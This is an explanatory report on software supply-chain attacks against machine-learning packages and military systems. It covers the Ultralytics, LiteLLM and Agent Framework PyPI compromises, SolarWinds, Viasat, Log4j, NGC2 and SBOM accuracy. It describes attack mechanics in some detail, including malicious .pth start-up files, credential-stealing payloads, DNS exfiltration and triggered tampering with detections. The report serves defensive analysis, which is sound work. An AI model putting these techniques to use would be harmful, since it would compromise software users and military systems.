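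The attacker published a second set of releases by a different method, using an old PyPI token that the pipeline could still access. A PyPI token is a long password-like string that lets its holder upload new versions. Ultralytics had by then adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts releases from a named pipeline and gives it credentials that soon expire. The token may have been left over from before that change, and nobody had revoked it. In total, the attacker published four malicious versions.

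Investigators could tell the two methods apart because the pipeline left public, signed records of what it published. The first malicious releases had these records, which suggested that the attackers had tampered with the source code or the build. The later ones had no such records and no matching activity in the repository, which suggested that the attackers had uploaded them with a stolen token.

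The malicious code downloaded and ran XMRig, a program that uses the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the infected versions were available for more than 12 hours in total. Users discovered the attack. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes two of their reports. One pointed out that the code of version 8.3.41 on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub. The other complained of a processor running at 100%, a symptom that an attacker who only copied a few files would not have caused.

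The hypothetical drone-video detector uses the Ultralytics package from this case to find vehicles. If the contractor's pipeline had fetched the newest version on 4 December, it would have built the malicious code into the container image. The code could not have downloaded its miner in a command post without an internet connection, but it could have done so on the contractor's servers, which would probably have been online.

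An attacker with a military aim could have written a payload that interfered with the detector, which the known payload did not do. Code inside the package runs in the same program as the detector, so it can read every frame and change every result. It could leave out certain vehicles or report vehicles that aren't there, and the map would still look normal to the staff.

PyPI's analysis mentions no military user of the package, but this is weak evidence either way, because PyPI cannot track how people use the packages they download and armed forces seldom publish lists of their components. The contractor's use of Ultralytics therefore remains an assumption.

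### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM lets programs call language models from many companies through a single interface. A staff tool that summarised reports might use it, but the detector would not. An organisation can also run LiteLLM as a proxy, a shared server through which all its programs reach their models. The proxy needs the access keys for each model service.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that checks code and container images for known vulnerabilities. According to Aqua Security (2026), which develops Trivy, the attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions environment in late February and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed that incident on 1 March, but on 19 March the attackers used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy and malicious versions of two components that build pipelines use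 to install and run it.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, reproduces a statement in which LiteLLM's maintainers named this check as the likely source of the compromise. PyPI's report also traces the exposure of the project's upload token to Trivy. The maintainers had trusted Trivy enough to run it where it could reach the credentials for publishing their software. Trivy was not among the packages that LiteLLM's users installed, so those users had little reason to think about it.

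On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 13 minutes later they added version 1.82.8. In *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, Schaumann (2026) warned a public mailing list on open-source security that the code stole credentials and installed a backdoor. The files it looked for included records of typed commands, database settings and cryptocurrency wallets (Willison, 2026). The malware could also spread through Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The attackers had registered a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own to receive the stolen data, so a quick look at network traffic might not have aroused suspicion.

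The files listed as evidence in OSV's advisory indicate that the two versions started the malicious code in different ways. In 1.82.7 the attackers had altered the code of the LiteLLM proxy, so the malware would run only when a program loaded that code. In 1.82.8 they added a Python start-up file, which needs no such step. PyPI's summary is less exact and describes malware that ran on installation.

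Each time Python starts, it reads every start-up file (a file whose name ends in .pth) in the folder where pip installs packages. These files mainly list other folders where Python should look for code. However, Python executes any line in them that begins with "import", and some legitimate packages use this to prepare their settings. A malicious package can use it to run code in every Python program on that installation, including programs unrelated to the package. Running pip also triggers the code, because pip is written in Python.

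An accidental flaw in code that a program never calls usually does no harm, but a start-up file runs even if the program never uses the package. If the detector's container image included a package with a malicious start-up file as a forgotten transitive dependency, that file would run every time the detector started.

The start-up file also led to the discovery of the attack. Integrity360, a security company, reports that a bug in the file made processes multiply until they crashed a machine at the company FutureSearch, whose staff then investigated and alerted PyPI. This happened about an hour after the first upload. A more careful programmer would have avoided the bug, and the malware might then have gone unnoticed for longer.

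The attackers tried to slow the response by flooding the public GitHub discussion of the problem from hundreds of automated accounts and closing it as "not planned" from a maintainer's account they had taken over. Users who looked there for a warning could have concluded that the maintainers had dismissed the report. PyPI received 13 reports through its own separate channel and blocked the package after the malicious versions had been downloaded more than 119,000 times.

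According to LiteLLM, its team then checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed them independently. The maintainers also rebuilt their release pipeline. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced the first release from the new pipeline on 30 March and listed isolated environments and stricter separation of the release steps among the changes.

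### Microsoft's Agent Framework, November 2026

Microsoft's Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps. Its Python package, agent-framework, is a meta-package, which mainly installs other packages. On the evening of 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of agent-framework on PyPI, 33 minutes apart.

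What the attacker first obtained remains unknown. Microsoft confirmed in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026) that the uploads were unauthorised and that the malicious code was in the published packages, not in the source repository, but gave no cause. The security company Wiz, in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), found that the first malicious version differed from the project's usual releases. The developers normally publish an installable file and a source archive alongside a matching version of the framework's core package. The malicious version came as an installable file only, without a new core package, and the repository had no record of a release with that number. This suggests that the attacker built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly, which would require permission to publish under the project's name.

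The attacker relied on Microsoft's reputation and on automatic updates. Anyone whose settings accepted the newest version could receive the malicious one without choosing to. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* notes that the software also kept working normally, because the malicious versions still installed the genuine core package.

Both versions contained a start-up file that launched a credential stealer whenever Python started. The attacker gave the files names that suggested routine diagnostics. The stealer searched environment variables for names containing words such as "token" or "password", read dozens of files where developers keep credentials, and looked for secrets in the settings of other running programs. The second version had the code in files with different names, so a search for the first version's file names would have missed it.

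The stealer also tried to obtain new credentials. Microsoft's Azure cloud can issue a temporary identity token to a program so that its developers don't need to store a password. Malicious code running in the same environment can request one too. The first version requested tokens for 12 Azure services, and the second added requests through GitHub Actions. It is unclear how many requests worked, but according to KBY Technologies, the security company JFrog found that one was malformed and would have failed.

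Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* argues that the releases affected build pipelines most. Pipelines often reinstall their packages on each run and may hold credentials for source code, cloud services and publishing. A pipeline that ran while the malicious releases were available could leak all of these credentials within seconds.

Security companies noticed the attack quickly. KBY Technologies reports that OX Security was still studying the first version when the second appeared. Neither was available from PyPI an hour after the first upload. The attacker also accidentally limited the damage by having the stealer send its data to a free public service for testing web requests, which Read found had captured at most 50 messages. A single message could still contain working credentials for a company's cloud account.

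Deleting the versions from PyPI did not remove copies already downloaded. Taylor told users to look for them in container images, caches and companies' internal copies of PyPI, treat any affected machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach, and rebuild the machine from a clean image. Uninstalling the package was not enough and could make matters worse, because running pip starts Python, which would set off the stealer again. Microsoft also took the framework's repository offline as a precaution, and on 1 December Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported the company had given no date for reopening it.

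If a defence contractor had built a container image with the newest agent-framework during that hour, the stealer would have run in the contractor's pipeline and remained in the finished image. In a command post without internet access, it would have tried and failed to send data each time Python started, but the more important theft would already have happened at the contractor.

### How stolen credentials lead to the next package

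The malicious code in torchtriton, LiteLLM and Agent Framework collected credentials, and only the Ultralytics cryptocurrency miner made money directly from victims' machines. Stolen credentials are useful partly because programmers' computers and build pipelines hold tokens for publishing other packages. PyPI accepts uploads from anyone with a valid token, so a thief can publish in the owner's name.

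PyPI's report describes a cycle in which developers install the latest version of a compromised package and the malware copies their PyPI and GitHub tokens. The attackers use those tokens to compromise the developers' own packages, then steal tokens from the users of those packages. In March 2026, the attackers moved this way from the security scanner Trivy to LiteLLM. PyPI also links the Trivy exposure to malicious releases of telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service. A developer who watched only for attacks on machine-learning projects would therefore have missed part of the campaign.

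To stop the cycle, a victim has to cancel every credential that the malware could have read, including forgotten ones. Ultralytics had moved to a safer way of publishing, but its old token still worked. In June 2026, Microsoft disabled more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after hackers compromised them. *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes the compromise to credentials that had not been changed after an earlier theft. Earlier that year, attackers had used a stolen PyPI token to compromise durabletask, another of Microsoft's Python packages. Read has found no link between that incident and the attack on Agent Framework.

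A defence contractor could enter this cycle without being targeted. Its build pipeline might hold tokens for accessing its private source code and submitting images to a military repository. If the contractor installed the same package as thousands of civilian developers, malware that collects their credentials would collect these tokens as well. The attackers would then have to recognise what they had, or sell it to someone who did. With a token for the source code, they could alter the detector itself and let the contractor's pipeline build and deliver it under the contractor's name.

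## Have supply-chain failures reached armed forces?

Software supply-chain failures have reached armed forces and defence ministries several times since 2019. The best-known cases involve a network-management tool, satellite modems, a logging library and a security program. None involved a machine-learning package. Alexandra Paulus of the German think tank SWP discusses several such incidents in *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces* (2025). Her definition of supply-chain risk covers malicious code, honest mistakes by suppliers, abuse of suppliers' access to customers' systems, and unmaintained software.

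### SolarWinds, 2019–20

According to Paulus, Russia's foreign intelligence service inserted malware into updates for Orion, a SolarWinds program that administrators use to monitor and manage computer networks. McKeown, Joyce and Chase (2021) told US senators in their written statement, *Future Cybersecurity Architectures*, that the altered update carried SolarWinds's genuine digital signature and that thousands of administrators downloaded it.

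The Pentagon was running 1,500 copies of Orion, and 560 of them contained the backdoor. David McKeown, its chief information security officer, gave these figures at a hearing transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Future Cybersecurity Architectures* (2021). He said his staff had checked the department's sensors, sent teams to examine a few cases more closely, and found no sign of compromise. Federal News Network took this to mean that nobody had used the backdoor before the Pentagon closed it.

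Paulus, however, writes that Russian intelligence gained access to Pentagon systems. The testimony is more direct evidence, but it comes from an organisation that has an interest in reassuring people, and McKeown expected the checks to continue for some time. He and the other witnesses also wrote that the Pentagon "must assume" its network is compromised, although they maintained that this attack had not compromised it.

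Sources disagree in the same way about the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear weapons stockpile. Paulus lists it among the agencies that the attackers entered. Its parent, the Energy Department, found malware only on business networks and said that the agency's essential security work was unaffected, according to PubKGroup's *DOE*. SC Media reported, however, that the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, held that the government could not say conclusively that the intruders had left every federal network that had downloaded the update.

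Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, said the Pentagon escaped because its networks were centrally controlled. Commanders could order every unit to install a patch, check for intruders and report back. This approach depends on knowing where the affected program is installed. Finding 560 copies of a product bought under its own name is much easier than finding a small library inside hundreds of other products.

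### The Viasat modems, February 2022

On the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe went offline. The modems used KA-SAT, a broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. The Ukrainian military also used Viasat's services. A subsidiary of another company operated the affected part of the network for Viasat.

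Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the intruder got in through a misconfigured VPN device, reached the network's management system, and sent commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat also shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

Sources disagree on whether this was a supply-chain attack. Paulus writes that Russian military intelligence hijacked Viasat's update mechanism to deliver malicious software. Viasat said in March 2022 that it had no evidence of supply-chain interference or misuse of its normal update process. Representatives of Viasat and the National Security Agency gave a fuller account at a conference in 2023. According to CyberMaterial's summary, *NSA and Viasat Detail Cyberattack Response* (2023), they said that the destructive program had arrived through software updates. They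 also revealed a separate line of attack, which CyberScoop reports drew on detailed technical knowledge of the system.

In each version, the attacker misused the operator's legitimate control over its customers' equipment. Paulus counts this as a supply-chain risk but acknowledges that some experts don't, because the attacker may not have changed the supplier's product.

The military effect is also uncertain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a "really huge loss in communications", which many journalists took to mean military communications. He later told Zetter, in *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, that the satellite link was only a backup and that forces could still coordinate over land lines. Critics replied that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites when Russia jammed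 their radios. But a person who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zetter that it had too few Viasat modems for the loss to matter greatly. EuRepoC (2023), a European research project that records cyber incidents, also judges that the effect on military and police communications was limited.

### Log4j in the Belgian defence ministry, December 2021

Log4j is an open-source library that Java programs use to record their activity. In December 2021, a flaw in it called Log4Shell became public. If an attacker got a vulnerable program to record specially written text, Log4j could fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The vulnerability was accidental, like those in PyTorch and Pillow, and it affected a very large number of products whose users had never chosen Log4j.

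Belgium's defence ministry detected an intrusion on 16 December and acknowledged it publicly three days later, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *EU declarations, DDoS attacks, and the erosion of norms and rules*. It attributed the breach to Log4Shell. CyberScoop's *Intruders leverage Log4j flaw to breach Belgian Defense Department* called the ministry the first reported high-profile government victim.

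The ministry took its network offline to check it. Staff could not send email to outsiders for almost four weeks, and some relied on WhatsApp for work, according to The Brussels Times' *Cyber attack on Defence network halted mail traffic for almost four weeks*. A union representative said staff could not even do simple internet research. Much of this disruption therefore came from the precautions, and it would be hard to take command software offline in the same way in the middle of a battle.

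These reports concern office systems and do not mention any effect on command software. It is also unclear whether the intruders took documents. When email returned, the defence minister's office would not comment on the cause, so the link to Log4j is based on what officials said in the first days. In July 2022 Belgium blamed Chinese hacker groups for attacks on the ministry, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese hackers target Belgian ministries*.

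Of these four incidents, the Belgian one most resembles the danger to machine-learning software, because the attackers reportedly got in through a flaw in an open-source library that developers had built into other products.

### CrowdStrike and missing updates

A supplier can also disable its customers' computers by mistake. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update for its Falcon protection software. About 8.5 million Windows devices crashed as they started up. Technicians had to reset them by hand, and needed physical access to those with encrypted disks.

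The Pentagon and several defence contractors used Falcon. General C.Q. Brown, then the highest-ranking US military officer, said the same day that there had been "no impact on DoD operations". According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Chiefs Chairman says DoD operations not affected by widespread CrowdStrike ‘glitch’* (2024), he limited this to the reports he had by then. His statement concerned operations, so it doesn't rule out crashes on individual military computers.

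Automatic updates made the CrowdStrike failure worse, but armed forces still need updates. Ukraine's F-16 fighter jets have a module that jams enemy radar, and its software needs regular updates as the enemy changes frequencies. Only the US Air Force could supply those updates when the Trump administration briefly suspended military aid in March 2025. Paulus argues that without the updates the aircraft would lose this protection and presumably stay on the ground.

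### The Army's memo on NGC2

The case closest to machine-learning command software is a warning about weaknesses, not a known attack. In 2025 Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said it had a working version in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract.

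In an internal memo signed on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology chief responsible for authorising the prototype, found that any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no record of what users did. Chiulli wrote that the Army "cannot verify that the software itself is secure" and should treat the system as "very high risk", because an adversary could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

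Some of the applications came from third parties and had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities. Three more, which the Army was still reviewing, each had over 200 vulnerabilities that needed assessment. These figures come from a Reuters report that BNN Bloomberg published as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. The report does not mention machine-learning libraries or specify whether the flaws were in the companies' own code or in packages they used.

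Many of the flaws in the larger counts may have been impossible to exploit, but the Army couldn't know which ones were dangerous until somebody checked them. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's explanation that there "seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system".

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform, which does not contradict the findings about other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and mitigate vulnerabilities. Collins (2025) reported that the Army had worked with the developer on this. Neither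 the companies nor Garciga disputed the published counts in these replies.

By August 2026 the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising command and control, said each application now went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use. Army leaders said they had excluded vendors who could not meet the security requirements. If the Army applies these checks consistently, they resolve the memo's complaint about unassessed software. They might not catch sabotage, since a scan for known flaws can miss malicious code that nobody has reported yet.

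During a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one NGC2 application and automatically isolated the application. Investigators then had to find out whether an attacker had compromised it. Axios did not report what they found, so the cause may have been anything from a harmless error to an attack.

More units now depend on these checks. In September 2026, the III Armored Corps became the first to replace an older network with NGC2 under the Army's new fielding process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The companies that the Army hired in October will add more applications.

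### Secrecy and the missing case

None of these incidents put a malicious machine-learning package into a fielded command system, but that is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Paulus notes that attacks on military targets often remain secret, and she assumes that some publicly known incidents had an undisclosed military side.

The Pentagon's handling of earlier incidents supports her point. During the CrowdStrike failure, the Pentagon declined to discuss the state of its networks "for operational security reasons", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD ‘monitoring’ networks in wake of CrowdStrike outage*. The full version of the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Components' Response to the SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (2022) is classified, and only a redacted copy is public.

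Armed forces rarely publish what software their command systems contain, so outsiders also can't check those systems against a list of malicious packages. Users reported the Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks, but any given command program has fewer users, and those who notice something strange may not be free to discuss it.

The lack of public reports is somewhat better evidence against long, conspicuous failures than against less visible ones. Anyone who wrote to the Belgian defence ministry could tell that its email had stopped working, but the public would not notice a stolen password or a few vehicles missing from a military map. Still, secrecy is not evidence of hidden attacks, and nobody can estimate from these cases how many there have been.

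### What a compromised library could do in the detector

If a malicious release of one of the hypothetical detector's packages reached the command post, its code would run with the detector's permissions. McKeown told senators that an intruder who had gained access to one military device could move to other computers, collect credentials, copy data out or shut down a service. Malicious code inside the detector could also change what the staff see. The following effects are inferences from how such software works and from the civilian cases, not reports of military incidents.

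| Effect | What the code could do | Does it need an outgoing connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Leak data | Copy video, detections or files and send them to the attacker | Yes |
| Steal credentials | Read passwords, keys and tokens on the machine | Not to collect or use them locally, but yes to send them out |
| Alter detections | Remove real vehicles or add false ones before the map shows them | No |
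| Stop the service | Crash the detector or use up the computer's memory | No |

To leak data, the code needs a route to the attacker, such as a direct internet connection or another compromised machine that could pass the data on. A continuous copy of drone video would be hard to hide, but a list of coordinates is tiny and could fit into DNS lookups like those that the false torchtriton package used. On an air-gapped network, which has no link to the internet or to less trusted networks, the data would stay inside unless somebody carried it out.

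A backdoor that needs instructions from outside also needs a connection to receive them. After defenders cut the SolarWinds backdoor off from its control server, McKeown considered a successful attack through the remaining copies unlikely. Cutting the connection would not stop code that already contained all its instructions.

Even if the malicious code could not send stolen credentials out of the network, it could use them to log in to other machines in the command post. In the 2025 prototype of NGC2, one user's login would have given access to every application, and without a record of users' actions, the staff would have struggled to reconstruct what the intruder did.

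The thief may also succeed without reaching the command post. In the 2010s, people linked to Chinese intelligence broke into cloud providers and used that access to steal from the providers' customers. Paulus lists Huntington Ingalls Industries, which builds nuclear-powered submarines for the US Navy, among the targets. Credentials stolen from a contractor's build pipeline could give an attacker a similar opportunity.

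The code does not need a connection to alter detections. The attacker could write it to act only after a certain date, in a certain area, or when a particular pattern appeared in the video. Tests before delivery would then probably look normal. The attacker would have to know how the detector represents a vehicle, but much of that information is public if the package is open-source.

Human checks, like those on Maven's labels, would catch some of these changes. A person watching the video might notice that a marked vehicle wasn't there. A vehicle that the code had removed would be harder to catch because there would be no label to check, although another sensor or a soldier on the ground might report it.

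Stopping the detector would be the simplest attack and the easiest to notice. It would do the most damage if the code stopped many copies at once, just as the enemy attacked. The harm would then depend on what else the staff could use. At the Army's 2026 exercise in the Mojave Desert, connectivity problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of NGC2. Other soldiers were still learning to use their new tablets and kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

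### Why armed forces may be more exposed

Paulus argues that supply-chain failures threaten armed forces more than other organisations, partly because military work can't stop in an emergency. A mistake that would delay deliveries at a civilian company can endanger lives when it disrupts military logistics, although this doesn't make such a mistake more likely.

Paulus also argues that failures are hard to prevent or repair. Armed forces depend on specialised suppliers and their proprietary technology, so they have little power to demand better security and often no alternative when a supplier stops maintaining a product. Procurement officials must also follow slow rules written for hardware such as tanks and ships. Many forces don't have a complete list of the software they use. Paulus wants governments to demand more of suppliers, and armed forces to keep better track of their software.

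She thinks poor connections between weapons, sensors and networks currently limit some of the danger. Armed forces are now trying to connect more of their equipment and change its functions through software updates. NGC2 is part of this trend, and its common data layer could let a compromised application reach more systems.

Even so, an enemy may prefer another method. Paulus points out that a spy or saboteur might find it easier to bribe an insider. During a war, destroying a position with conventional weapons is often cheaper and faster than a cyber operation. An attacker who compromises a public package can't be sure that any command system will install it, or when. Compromising a package is more attractive to someone who wants access to many organisations and can wait to see which ones install it.

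## What does a software bill of materials reveal, and what does it miss?

The Pentagon ordered Orion by name, but libwebp, a small library for decoding images, reaches users inside other programs. Many programs contained it in 2023, when attackers were exploiting a flaw in it. To find such a component, an administrator needs a list of what each program contains. A software bill of materials (SBOM) provides that list in a machine-readable form, and some governments require suppliers to provide one.

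### What the list contains

The US telecommunications agency NTIA says a software bill of materials (SBOM) should at least record who compiled the SBOM and when, and give each component's name, version, supplier, unique identifier and relationship to the other components. Many SBOMs also include each component's licence and hash, a short code that changes if the file changes.

The two dominant formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, develops SPDX, and OWASP, a non-profit for software security, develops CycloneDX. Both formats can hold the NTIA minimum, but neither enforces it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, point out that CycloneDX has only two mandatory fields, the format's name and its version. A valid CycloneDX file can therefore contain no components.

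A shortened CycloneDX list for the hypothetical drone-video detector might have looked like this in early September 2023:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.5",
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2023-09-04T09:00:00Z",
    "component": {
      "type": "application", "bom-ref": "detector",
      "name": "vehicle-detector", "version": "1.4"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library", "bom-ref": "opencv",
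      "name": "opencv-python", "version": "4.8.0.76",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/opencv-python@4.8.0.76"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "detector", "dependsOn": ["opencv"] }
  ]
}
```

The line that begins with "purl" (package URL) uniquely identifies the package by its source, here PyPI, and its name and version. The last part records that the detector depends directly on OpenCV. A full list would have similar entries for PyTorch, Ultralytics, all their dependencies and the Linux packages in the container image.

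The contractor could make this list at three different points, with different results:

| Made from | What the tool examines | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The files in which developers declare dependencies | Exact versions, and packages that developers declare but never install |
| A build | What the build pipeline fetches and compiles | Anything that somebody adds to the image afterwards |
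| A finished image | The packages and files in the image | Tools that ran only during the build, and libraries compiled into other files |

### Following a new flaw to a command post

The libwebp flaw, CVE-2023-4863, shows how the list should work. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2023-183* (2023), published on 29 September, releases of opencv-python before 4.8.1.78 contained a vulnerable copy of libwebp. A scanner reading the detector's list would find opencv-python in the database, compare the listed version, 4.8.0.76, with 4.8.1.78, and report a match because it is older.

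*The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues, 2024) includes an example vulnerability report from Grype, a widely used scanner. The report gives the vulnerability's identifier and severity, the affected component and the version that fixes the flaw. Grype needs only the software bill of materials (SBOM), so an administrator can check a product without its source code or image. With a stored SBOM for every application, the administrator could check them all in one search.

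The search would identify version 1.4 of the detector but not the command posts that use it, because an SBOM describes a product and doesn't record where it is installed. To find those posts, the armed force needs a separate inventory of its machines.

A match also doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the flawed code. The supplier can address this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable note about one vulnerability in particular versions of a product. In it, the supplier marks those versions as affected, not affected, fixed, or under investigation. A supplier who answers "not affected" should give a reason, for instance that the product never runs the flawed code.

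The detector's contractor could argue that version 1.4 decodes only drone video and never opens the WebP images that libwebp handles. Administrators could then deal with more urgent matches first. The contractor would have to check again for version 1.5.

VEX statements could have saved the Army much of the work of assessing the applications in its 2025 NGC2 prototype, because the companies that wrote the applications know the code best. Paulus wants military suppliers to provide exploitability information along with the list of components.

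A supplier who issues a VEX statement is judging its own product, and "not affected" is the answer that requires the least work. A buyer can test a stated reason but has little to examine if the supplier gives none. Honest engineers also make mistakes. For example, some developers thought outsiders could not reach Ray on their own computers, and discovered that they were wrong. A supplier can also assess only the components it knows about.

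### How accurate the lists are

Few open-source projects publish an SBOM for others to use. SESAM's *Beyond just a list of dependencies* searched 26,823 GitHub repositories for SBOMs that served a real purpose, such as legal compliance or vulnerability management, and found 620 files. A contractor that wants an SBOM for its product will therefore usually have to generate most of it. Companies seem more interested than open-source projects. In a Linux Foundation survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 90% of 341 organisations were using SBOMs or planning to.

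Wang and colleagues ran six popular generators on 3,287 public repositories in October 2024 and repeated the experiment with newer versions a year later. For 100 Python projects, they also worked out the correct answer by reading each project's dependency files and code. Two people checked every entry, which produced a reference list of 660 packages. The generators of October 2024 compared with it as follows:

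| Generator | Share of the real packages it found | Share of its entries that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| gh-sbom (GitHub) | 58.5% | 73.8% |
| cdxgen | 43.0% | 29.8% |
| sbom-tool (Microsoft) | 24.4% | 14.5% |
| ORT | 16.9% | 12.0% |
| Syft | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| ScanCode | None | None |

GitHub's generator did best, but it produced usable lists for only 36 of the 100 projects because it depends on a setting that many owners had switched off. The last column may underrate some tools, because the reference list covered only dependencies evident from the project itself. A generator that looked up further transitive dependencies online could lose points for correct entries.

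Many of the errors begin with the projects, whose developers had given no explicit version for 74% of the 660 packages. A generator can omit the version, which prevents a scanner from matching the package reliably, or guess one, which may differ from the installed version. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) documents both guessed versions and generators that drop any dependency without an exact version. Some generators also ignored lock files that contained the exact versions.

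The generators' package lists rarely agreed. For Python projects, the average agreement between two tools' lists was 10% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Lists from a tool's 2024 and 2025 versions agreed only 47% on average for the same projects. A military office that compared the SBOMs of two releases to see what the contractor had changed could find many differences just because the contractor had updated its generator.

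Benedetti and colleagues measured how such errors affect the search for vulnerabilities. They installed 1,000 randomly chosen PyPI packages and recorded the known vulnerabilities in everything pip fetched. Then they gave the scanner Grype the SBOMs that five generators had made from the same projects' source folders. With SBOMs from cdxgen, the best of the five, an average of 17% of the vulnerabilities Grype reported were real, and it found 21% of the real ones.

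Judging by the totals, false alarms seem to have been the bigger problem. Cdxgen's lists led to 978 false alarms and only five missed vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the low average for vulnerabilities found. The researchers traced most false alarms to components that were never installed. About 75% of the dependencies in the SBOMs came from files that aren't used for installation.

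The team then built a generator into pip, so that it used the installer's method of choosing packages. Both averages rose to about 80%. The comparison somewhat favours this tool, because the researchers had also used pip to establish the correct answer. Even so, it makes sense to take the list from the program that installs the packages.

Both studies examined public civilian projects and ran the generators on source code. The error rates they found don't apply to an SBOM made from the detector's finished image, where each installed Python package has a record of its exact version. But if the contractor supplied an SBOM made from source code, the buyer could expect the same kind of errors.

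### Libraries hidden inside packages

A list made from the finished image can still omit libwebp. Python packages usually come as "wheels", zip files that the installer only has to unpack. Developers compile any C or C++ code beforehand and often pack the libraries it needs into the same file. Pip does not record these libraries as separate packages.

Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, installed the image library Pillow and scanned it with two common tools, Syft and OSV-Scanner. The tools found the Python package but none of the libraries inside it, which include libwebp and a library from XZ Utils (Larson, 2025, *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*). The security company Endor Labs had named such components "phantom dependencies" in 2023.

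Larson also checked the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. In 212 of them, developers had used auditwheel, a tool that copies system libraries into Linux packages. Of those, 37 contained a copy of libcrypto, which handles encryption. These figures are minimums, because he looked for the folder name that auditwheel uses and would have missed libraries added another way.

In the libwebp case, database editors made up for the missing entries by writing separate records for the packages that contained the library. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-175* (2023), which covers Pillow, appeared on 20 September, nine days before the OpenCV record. During those nine days, a scanner that relied on OSV could have warned about Pillow but not about the copy of libwebp in the detector's OpenCV. Even after the OpenCV record appeared, a search of the detector's SBOM for "libwebp" would have found nothing.

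The Python community accepted a remedy in April 2025. *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025) reserves a folder inside each wheel for SBOM files. Installers such as pip must keep these files when they unpack the wheel, so that scanners can read them after installation. Larson rebuilt Pillow with such a file and scanned it again, and this time the scanner found the bundled libraries.

The standard is optional and accepts any SBOM format. PyPI may check the files but doesn't have to. Adoption began fairly quickly. The Python Software Foundation (2025) reported in August that the developers of NumPy, a mathematics library on which much machine-learning software depends, were considering the standard. Larson counted more than 300 projects on PyPI that included the new files in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* That is a small share of PyPI, but most Python packages have no hidden libraries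 to declare. Auditwheel has also adopted the standard, so many maintainers can add the files without extra work when they next build a release.

The detector still has two gaps. The change does not apply to earlier releases, so a contractor who keeps an old version of a package gets no new information about it. Build tools also cannot describe a bundled library automatically unless it comes from a source with its own records, such as a Linux distribution. OpenCV's developers fixed libwebp in OpenCV's own repository, which suggests that they keep a copy of the library's code there, so somebody would probably have to write its entry by hand.

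### Names, databases and copied code

A correct entry is useful only if the scanner can match it to a record, and package names make this difficult. Developers install OpenCV as "opencv-python" but load it in code as "cv2". Wang and colleagues note that a generator that works from the code may therefore look up the wrong package. Duplicates also cause problems. In cdxgen's lists for Python projects, about a fifth of the packages shared a name with another entry. One project's list had two entries for the same version of the website tool jekyll, with slightly different identifiers and a licence in only one of them.

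The contractor could also create a mismatch by fixing a flaw in its own copy of OpenCV. If it kept the old version number, scanners would still report the fixed flaw. If it renamed the copy, scanners would no longer report the OpenCV flaws that remained in it.

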